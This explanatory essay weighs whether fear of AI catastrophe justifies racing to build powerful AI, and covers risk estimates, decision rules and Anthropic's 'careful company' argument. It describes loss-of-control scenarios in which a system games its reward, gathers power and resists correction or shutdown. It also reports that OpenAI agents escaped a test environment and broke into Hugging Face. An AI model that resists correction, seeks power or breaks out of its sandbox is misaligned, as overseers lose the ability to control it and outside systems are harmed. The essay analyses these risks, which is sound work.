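# Catastrophic risk as an argument for building powerful AI faster

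## How fear of catastrophe became an argument for building AI faster

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems, or the people who control them, will kill or subjugate a large part of humanity. Some people who take that possibility seriously want governments to halt work on the most powerful systems. Others want their own company or country to build those systems sooner, because they expect someone worse to build them first otherwise, or because they think waiting is itself dangerous.

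Both conclusions came up in a single week of September 2026, which Axios described in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but still thought the company was trying its best. On the day of Coxon's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join one. He said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Coxon and Bessent had different harms in mind, but both used catastrophe-driven reasoning, which means choosing a policy mainly because of an extreme harm it might cause or prevent.

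### Basic terms and the two catastrophes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are being developed at a given time. Developers aim to go beyond the present frontier and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability at almost every intellectual task. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) excludes chess computers from this category because they are clever in only one narrow field, and corporations because they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. "Powerful AI" loosely means AGI or anything more capable.

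Accelerating AI means reaching a given level of capability sooner than would otherwise happen. If a company releases a model one month before a rival would have released an equally capable one, it has accelerated the frontier by at most a month. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes pacing as companies continuing to train models but taking the time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so.

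Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Failing at this leads to the catastrophe that Coxon and Hubinger fear, loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that approximates what they want, and capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and when no one can switch the system off, so a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to gather power and resist correction, even if it hated no one. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its top goal is to make paperclips.

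In a domination catastrophe, the AI obeys, and the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the expected route. AGI automates most labour and research, its owner's economy and technology grow faster than its rivals', and this lead produces military superiority. The owner then has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all rivals. An authoritarian government, a company, or a small group inside a company might use that advantage to make its rule worldwide and permanent.

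Loss of control would harm every competitor, whichever of them caused it, while domination would spare the winner. In the formal model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), loss of control does not affect any player's decision to race, because it harms them all regardless of who causes it. Progress in safety research also affects the two dangers differently. A reliable alignment method would make loss of control less likely, but it would also give whoever built superintelligence first an obedient system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore suggest that evidence against an AI takeover might raise the probability of catastrophic misuse.

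Writers use different thresholds for "catastrophe". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the deaths of at least 100 million people, or something of comparable moral weight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reserves "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. These include permanent dystopia as well as extinction, so lasting domination would qualify. Other dangers include terrorists using AI to design a pathogen and one state starting a war to stop another from finishing its AGI. But the dispute over speed is mostly about how much risk of losing control people should accept to avoid being dominated.

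### The argument in five premises

The argument that catastrophic risk is a reason to build powerful AI faster depends on something like the following five premises, in which "we" means the arguer's company or country.

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not we build it.
2. It could be catastrophic.
3. How bad it is depends on who builds it and when.
4. If we move faster, we improve who builds it or when.
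5. The risk that our speed adds is smaller than the risk that it removes.

Therefore we should build it faster.

The argument assumes that powerful AI will arrive "whether or not we build it". Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they report that many now expect AGI within a decade. These forecasts already include the work of the company or country that is deciding what to do. If the technology would arrive much later without that work, the company or country cannot treat the arrival as a given and its own programme as merely a response to it.

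Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a selfish version of premise 3 from a moral one. In the selfish version, a government that cares only for its own citizens needs to believe that a rival's dominance would hurt them. Someone who claims to speak for humanity has the greater burden of showing that the world as a whole would fare much better under one winner than under another.

The comparison in premise 5 can lead reasonable people to accept a high risk of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who estimate that a new AI weapon has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but that they have a 99% chance of losing a war without it. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may rationally accept the 10% risk, even though extinction would also kill everyone who had no part in the war.

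A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on premises 4 and 5. Suppose that at its normal pace a careful laboratory has a 40% chance of building powerful AI first, and a reckless rival has a 60% chance. Catastrophe follows in 10% of cases if the careful laboratory wins and in 30% if the rival does. The total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%, or 22%. If the careful laboratory speeds up, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but haste raises the danger of its own system to 15%. The total risk falls to 19.5%, so speeding up makes catastrophe slightly less likely. If haste had raised that danger to 20% instead, the total would be 23% and premise 5 would fail. Premise 4 fails if the rival speeds up too. The chances of winning then return to 40% and 60%, both systems are more dangerous (say 15% and 35%), and the total is 27%. All three cases assume that AI could be catastrophic and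 that the rival is the worse builder.

Those who argue for slowing down mostly accept premises 1 to 3. They hold that when one side speeds up its rivals do too, so everyone arrives sooner but in nearly the same order, and that haste adds more danger than a change of winner would remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon, that it confers a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets it and that other states are racing or likely to. They still conclude that racing is in no country's interest. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it, so they reach every level of capability knowing less about safety than they otherwise would. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country that was certain its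 opponent would race should race too. Their case relies on the belief that a country can influence what its opponent does.

Some opponents of speed reject an earlier step in the argument. If the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is right, it makes no difference who builds superintelligence. Others reject premise 1 and think an enforced international ban could prevent superintelligence from being built.

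### Four arguments for speed, and one that is something else

The argument for speed takes four forms.

- **The careful company.** A laboratory that takes safety seriously should be at the frontier, because less careful laboratories will be there anyway.
- **The hostile state.** A democracy must build powerful AI before an authoritarian rival does and uses it to dominate everyone else.
- **The cost of delay.** Every year without powerful AI costs lives that it could have saved and leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that it could have removed.
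- **Speed as a means to safety.** Researchers learn how to align powerful systems by studying them and putting them to work, so building them sooner brings the solution sooner.

The rival-first argument is that one should build powerful AI quickly because a more reckless or hostile actor would otherwise build it first. It includes both the argument that a careful company should build it first and the argument for building it before a hostile state does.

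Wanting AI sooner for its ordinary benefits is different from wanting it sooner to prevent a catastrophe. Investors want returns, patients want cures, and finance ministers want growth. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today", and meant a race for customers. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask how a person would react to learning that AI could never be catastrophic. Someone who wanted the ordinary benefits would want to go even faster, while someone who wanted speed only to forestall a dangerous rival would no longer have a reason for it. Arguments about the harm from delay are the closest to borderline, and they count as arguments from catastrophe only when that harm is itself extreme.

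The two motives mix in public life. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could express either one, as could "Winning the Race" in the title of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan.

### How the reasoning arose

The idea that people must hurry to build a dangerous machine to survive is as old as serious writing about superintelligence. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, which would do the same in turn, causing an "intelligence explosion". The first one would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell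 people how to control it. With that proviso, which Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reproduces, Good conceded that he did not know how to control the machine.

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who went through Good's papers, connects the urgency to the Cold War: Good saw an arms race and other problems that human thinking seemed unable to solve. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also reports that Good changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, written for an award ceremony but not read aloud there, Good suspected that "survival" in his famous sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition, now the most common reason people give for building faster, would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over.

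Bostrom's 2003 paper contains a more careful version of the early optimism. He warned of a superintelligence that serves only a select group and of one that well-meaning programmers have given the wrong goal. He then considered the order in which dangerous technologies might arrive. If advanced nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its use in war or terrorism and then survive superintelligence as well. If superintelligence came first, it could help remove the threat from nanotechnology, and humanity would face one major risk instead of two. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". This follows if superintelligence is about as dangerous early as late. But if extra years of preparation would make it much safer, waiting could be worth the exposure to nanotechnology. The paper does not estimate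 how much safety those years would add or how much risk nanotechnology would pose.

In 2015 this reasoning became the basis for a funded project. Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk on 25 May that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The project became OpenAI. Altman's email contains premise 1 and much of premises 3 and 4, but he did not ask whether a second contender would make the contest more dangerous.

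Musk feared domination. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes in *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI's founders had set out to be the better builder, but they soon disagreed about which of them could be trusted in that role. Two of Musk's co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, agreed with him that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they objected to a structure for OpenAI in which Musk could become the dictator.

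By 2023 concern about extinction had reached the top of the industry. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it as heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement committed its signatories to premise 2 but did not commit them to any view on pace, which is partly why people who wanted a halt and people who ran the race could both sign it. Amodei wrote three years later that slowing down in 2023 would have made little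 sense, since researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and Amodei dates the resulting jump in the rate of progress to about the summer of 2026. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days later that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Over the summer its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the company paused parts of its frontier development. Faster progress strengthens the cases for both racing and slowing down. A developer six months ahead of its rivals has a larger advantage when systems improve greatly in that time, but it also has less time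 to check each system before the next one exists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a slower pace but rejected a pause, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

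## How likely the catastrophe is and how much weight it should carry

Testing premise 5, that speed removes more risk than it adds, requires a probability for each catastrophe and a rule for weighing one catastrophe against another. People's estimates of these probabilities differ by factors of a hundred or more, and several well-known rules for dealing with catastrophe give no answer when both options could lead to one.

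### Where the probabilities come from

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers cannot count past cases and have to rely on people's judgement. The most cited figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the survey that Rendall and colleagues cite for its 2047 forecast. It surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, most of them answered one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third. The means were higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

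The version with the higher median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Another version, with a median of only 5%, asked about the same outcome caused by future AI advances of any kind. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, because an outcome from one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that knowing about AI does not make someone a good forecaster. The respondents' combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind, but OpenAI's model solved one in three years.

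The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by having people debate the risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and is summarised in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports the results for AI. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts'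 answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, if they had to trust anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the questions that have since resolved, and the results give little support for that preference. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, while specialists had given 24.6%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-range questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-range risk.

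None of these exercises examined how the danger depends on speed. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest in May and June 2026, when it gave a panel of experts two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress was slow and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The eight-point gap is at best an upper limit on the risk one company's haste could add, because no single company can move the world from the slow scenario to the rapid one.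 The estimates also leave out a takeover that kills few people.

People inside the industry have lately given higher figures over much shorter periods. In a September post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Hubinger put the risk at over 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Paul Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead at full speed. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a three-year figure of nearly 50% if the laboratories take no proactive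 steps. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in charge and that neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die", which is a weaker claim than extinction. Several figures near 10% therefore refer to quite different dangers.

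| Who answered | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
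| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

The choice of respondents can change the figure more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which an audience answered nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend an event about existential risk are presumably already worried about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) records specialists' estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI. It also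 finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the low figures, though safety specialists chose their field partly because they were worried.

A probability of doom doesn't determine which pace to prefer, either. Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed. Respondents were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to worry about a rival pulling ahead.

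### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not act on such figures at all. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. Extrapolating from smaller accidents does not help much because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present systems instead of the future ones that people fear. Scientists can estimate the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, though none ever has, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgement.

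Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a good track record, normally a reason to trust someone's judgement, is not enough here. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates rare dangers, but rare events contribute so little to the total score that exposing this would take about a hundred million predictions with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. This argument is strong against estimates of 1% where the true probability may be far lower. It is weaker against estimates of 5% or 10%, where the problem is that no one has a record of predicting anything similar.

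They also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess that reasonable people can reject. They advise governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and not to restrict AI development, because they expect restrictions to make the danger worse.

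A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. A government that decides without estimating the risk still acts as though it had an estimate. For example, suppose that slowing AI for a year would cost the world $1 trillion and that a catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of harm (both figures are invented). Refusing to slow down then makes sense only if the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points.

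The demand for justification is fair, but it applies to racing as well. A state that pours money into AI because a rival might otherwise dominate the world also relies on a probability without a reference class, and it exposes people abroad to a risk they never accepted. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that guesses cannot justify restricting AI, then guesses about Chinese domination cannot justify rushing it, which leaves ordinary reasons for speed, such as cures and profits.

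Their more recent work relies less on arguments about probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their tests human reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They think people and organisations change slowly, which will limit the speed of AI's effects. So they favour a broad set of defences, above all making society more resilient, and they now grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Resilience is useful whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. But a country still has to develop AI at some speed, and the best speed depends on the risk.

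Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, rejects the danger itself in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that the leading laboratories are "many, many key technical innovations away". That confidence looks hard to maintain after a year in which AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and took over part of the work of AI research. Newport also argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way, and he blames that attitude for the experiments that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. If he is right, reasoning based on a feared catastrophe can cause harm even if that catastrophe is impossible.

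Published estimates also tend to be treated as more certain as other people use them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the biological dangers it creates, treats the forecasts of the 2022 tournament as its gold standard, though it grants that they may be wrong. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assign a 15% risk of catastrophe to a country that races towards superintelligence and no risk to one that pauses. They base the 15% on surveys, including the one by Grace and colleagues, whose extinction question was about future AI in general and did not separate racing from pausing. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out the general problem that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom does not show.

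### Expected value

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the decision rules differ. A government has a dangerous rival and must decide whether to speed up its AI programme or slow it down.

| | Loss of control | Rival domination | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Slow down | 6% | 8% | 14% |

The example assumes that loss of control means extinction, whichever side's system causes it, that only one of the two catastrophes can happen, and that everything else is equal. It leaves out the benefits of AI for simplicity, though Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have built models that include them.

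The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If both catastrophes count as a loss of 100, the expected value is −15 for accelerating and −14 for slowing down, so slowing down is slightly better.

The rule requires an average, which is a problem when opinions vary as widely as they do about AI. Imagine a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is about 5%, even though the true risk is probably 0.1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calls averages misleading in such cases. His own best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true figure is below 3%. But a government that must act before it knows the true risk faces a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the average is right for an immediate decision. If the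 government can wait, the spread matters too, because extra time is worth more when it could reveal whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%. This is an argument for slowing down that the 5% figure doesn't show.

### Maximin and precaution

Some philosophers think expected value is the wrong rule when the probabilities are this uncertain. The main alternative, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, maximin rates the options equally because both could end in extinction. Comparing the next-worst outcomes does not break the tie, since both could also end in domination. Maximin ignores how likely the outcomes are, so it would still rate the options equally if accelerating carried a 90% risk of extinction and slowing down carried a one-in-a-million risk.

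The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends maximin only under conditions he takes from John Rawls. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the options they reject must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which rules out using maximin to guard against disasters that are merely imaginable.

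Anyone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor will think the condition about probabilities holds for AI. The condition about gains is doubtful, because many people hope AI will cure diseases and end poverty. The main obstacle is that maximin is attractive only when some option has a tolerable worst case. A country acting alone has no such option, because even if it slows down, its rival may still lose control of a superintelligence. An enforced worldwide halt might have a tolerable worst case, if it held and if humanity could survive its other dangers without superintelligence. Maximin could therefore support a worldwide ban without helping a single country decide whether to race.

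People who get a clear answer from worst-case thinking have usually left out one of the worst cases. Maximin would favour slowing down if only accelerating could end in extinction, and it would favour accelerating if permanent tyranny were worse than extinction and only slowing down could lead to it.

The precautionary principle does not settle whether to build powerful AI faster. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it gives no way to choose between measures. A stronger version forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything,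 including inaction, because every course carries some risk. Applied to AI, it would prohibit both accelerating, which could lead to loss of control, and slowing down, which could lead to domination.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the hazards, usually those that come to mind most easily. A researcher who has watched AI agents escape a test environment will think of loss of control, while an official who has spent a career on China will think of domination. Each can sincerely believe that their own position is the cautious one.

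One defence of precaution is that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. On this view, a company whose system escapes control and kills people has done something worse than a company that held back and let a tyrant win. That may be a good moral reason for a careful company to stay out of the race. It is less useful to a government, because citizens expect protection from foreign powers as well as from domestic accidents. Sunstein's own proposal is a narrower precautionary principle that applies to catastrophes and also counts the risks that precautions create.

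### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason for taking the worst cases seriously without abandoning expected value. Suppose a loss of 1 has a probability of one half, a loss of 2 a probability of one quarter, a loss of 4 a probability of one eighth, and so on. Each possible loss adds one half to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell to a quarter of its previous value each time the loss doubled, the total would be finite. A distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly, as in the first case.

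Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argues that such tails arise from ignorance. Scientists with few observations are unsure how widely outcomes could vary, and allowing for that uncertainty fattens the tail. In the standard economic model, the value of an extra unit of consumption also rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Together these assumptions make the expected benefit of a small, certain addition to future consumption infinite, so society should apparently give up almost everything it has to secure one. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He avoided the absurd conclusion by capping how bad the end of civilisation could be, and found that the amount society should give up then depends heavily on the cap. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions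 about the tail and people's aversion to risk.

Weitzman's result is a good argument against ignoring extreme outcomes just because they seem unlikely, but it doesn't help much in choosing between racing and slowing down. If both options have a fat tail, both expected losses are infinite, so the theorem can't be used to rank them. If the loss is capped, the comparison again depends on how likely each option makes a catastrophe.

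A similar problem arises when the stakes are finite but enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an immense reward. Pascal does not believe him, but however small a probability he assigns to the story, the mugger can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

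Arguments about extinction can give great weight to a tiny change in probability when they count everyone who might ever live. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) assumes that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of reasoning in mind when they compare concern about AI extinction to Pascal's wager.

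The comparison does not fit the estimates themselves, because a risk of 5% or 10% is larger than many risks that people insure against, and nobody needs to count trillions of future people to take it seriously. But it can fit claims about the effect of a particular decision. An AI company might argue that releasing its model a month earlier makes extinction a hundred-millionth less likely, and a critic might argue that it makes extinction more likely by the same amount. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, either claim would outweigh every other consideration. The size of the stakes makes it more important to know which claim is true, but it is not evidence for either, and no other evidence could settle the question.

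Ignoring very small probabilities has its own drawbacks. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every rule for choosing between risky options has at least one of three defects. It may require people to risk anything for a tiny chance at a large enough prize. It may permit them to pass up any gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank options inconsistently, placing A above B and B above C but not A above C. Treating a small chance as a certainty, as the George W. Bush administration's "one-percent doctrine" did, avoids none of these problems.

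### Two catastrophes at once

These rules are usually explained for a single danger. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes can make the wrong decisions if it assesses them one at a time, even when each assessment is correct.

Their model measures the benefit of removing a catastrophe by the share of consumption that people would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is the share that they would actually have to give up. Suppose that people would pay 20% to be rid of catastrophe A and 12% to be rid of catastrophe B, and that averting either costs 10%. Considered separately, both projects are worth doing. To compare combinations, Martin and Pindyck calculate

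(1 + the sum of the benefits) ÷ (the product of the cost factors).

With a standard risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a willingness to pay *w* gives a benefit of 1/(1 − *w*) − 1, and a cost *t* gives a cost factor of 1/(1 − *t*). Averting neither catastrophe scores 1, averting only B scores 1.023, averting both scores 1.123 and averting only A scores 1.125. The society should therefore avert A but not B, although B would be worth averting if it were the only danger. Averting A makes the future safer, so also averting B improves it by a smaller proportion but still costs 10%.

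The dispute over AI is harder than the choices in Martin and Pindyck's model, where averting one catastrophe does not make another more likely. With AI, reducing one risk increases another. In the illustrative choice, a defence ministry that considers only domination recommends accelerating, which cuts that risk from 8% to 3%. A safety agency that considers only loss of control recommends slowing down, which cuts that risk from 12% to 6%. The government cannot follow both recommendations, even though both are based on correct figures.

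Slowing down has a slightly lower total risk than accelerating, 14% compared with 15%, but small errors could reverse the result. If accelerating carried a 10% risk of loss of control instead of 12%, its total would fall to 13%, making it the better option. Accelerating would also be better if slowing down raised the risk of domination to 10% instead of 8%. Estimates of AI risk are nowhere near precise enough to rule out errors of two percentage points.

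The ranking also depends on how the two catastrophes compare. Let *s* be the number of times worse extinction is than domination. Accelerating is the better option only if

*s* × (12 − 6) < (8 − 3),

which means that *s* must be below about 0.83. On these estimates a person has to think domination at least 1.2 times as bad as extinction before racing makes sense. If extinction is twice as bad as domination, slowing down still wins after either of the two-point corrections. If it is ten times as bad, every percentage point that speed adds to the risk of losing control must buy more than ten points of protection from domination.

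The example favors acceleration in one way, because it counts only domination by a rival. The institute's 2026 panel thought that rapid progress could also threaten freedom within democracies. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. If winning the race made tyranny at home two percentage points more likely, the total for accelerating would be 17%.

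The calculation multiplies the severity of extinction by the difference that speed makes to its probability. If the risk of losing control were 12% at either pace, *s* would be multiplied by zero, and the severity of extinction would not affect the choice. Likewise, the severity of domination would not affect the choice if a country's speed did not change its chance of being dominated. Defenders of racing tend to argue that their own restraint would hardly change the risk of losing control, while their critics tend to argue that racing would hardly change the risk of domination.

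## The argument that a careful company should build it first

A company can always decline to build powerful AI, whereas a government cannot choose whether it has foreign rivals. A company that builds powerful AI while warning that it could be catastrophic therefore has to explain why its presence at the frontier makes the world safer. Anthropic has published the fullest explanation.

### The Race to the Top

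In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says he thinks the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If several companies can build powerful AI anyway, a company that makes better choices can lower the risk for everybody.

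The argument is that a careful company can most directly reduce catastrophic risk by building powerful AI before a less careful developer does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risk, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research.

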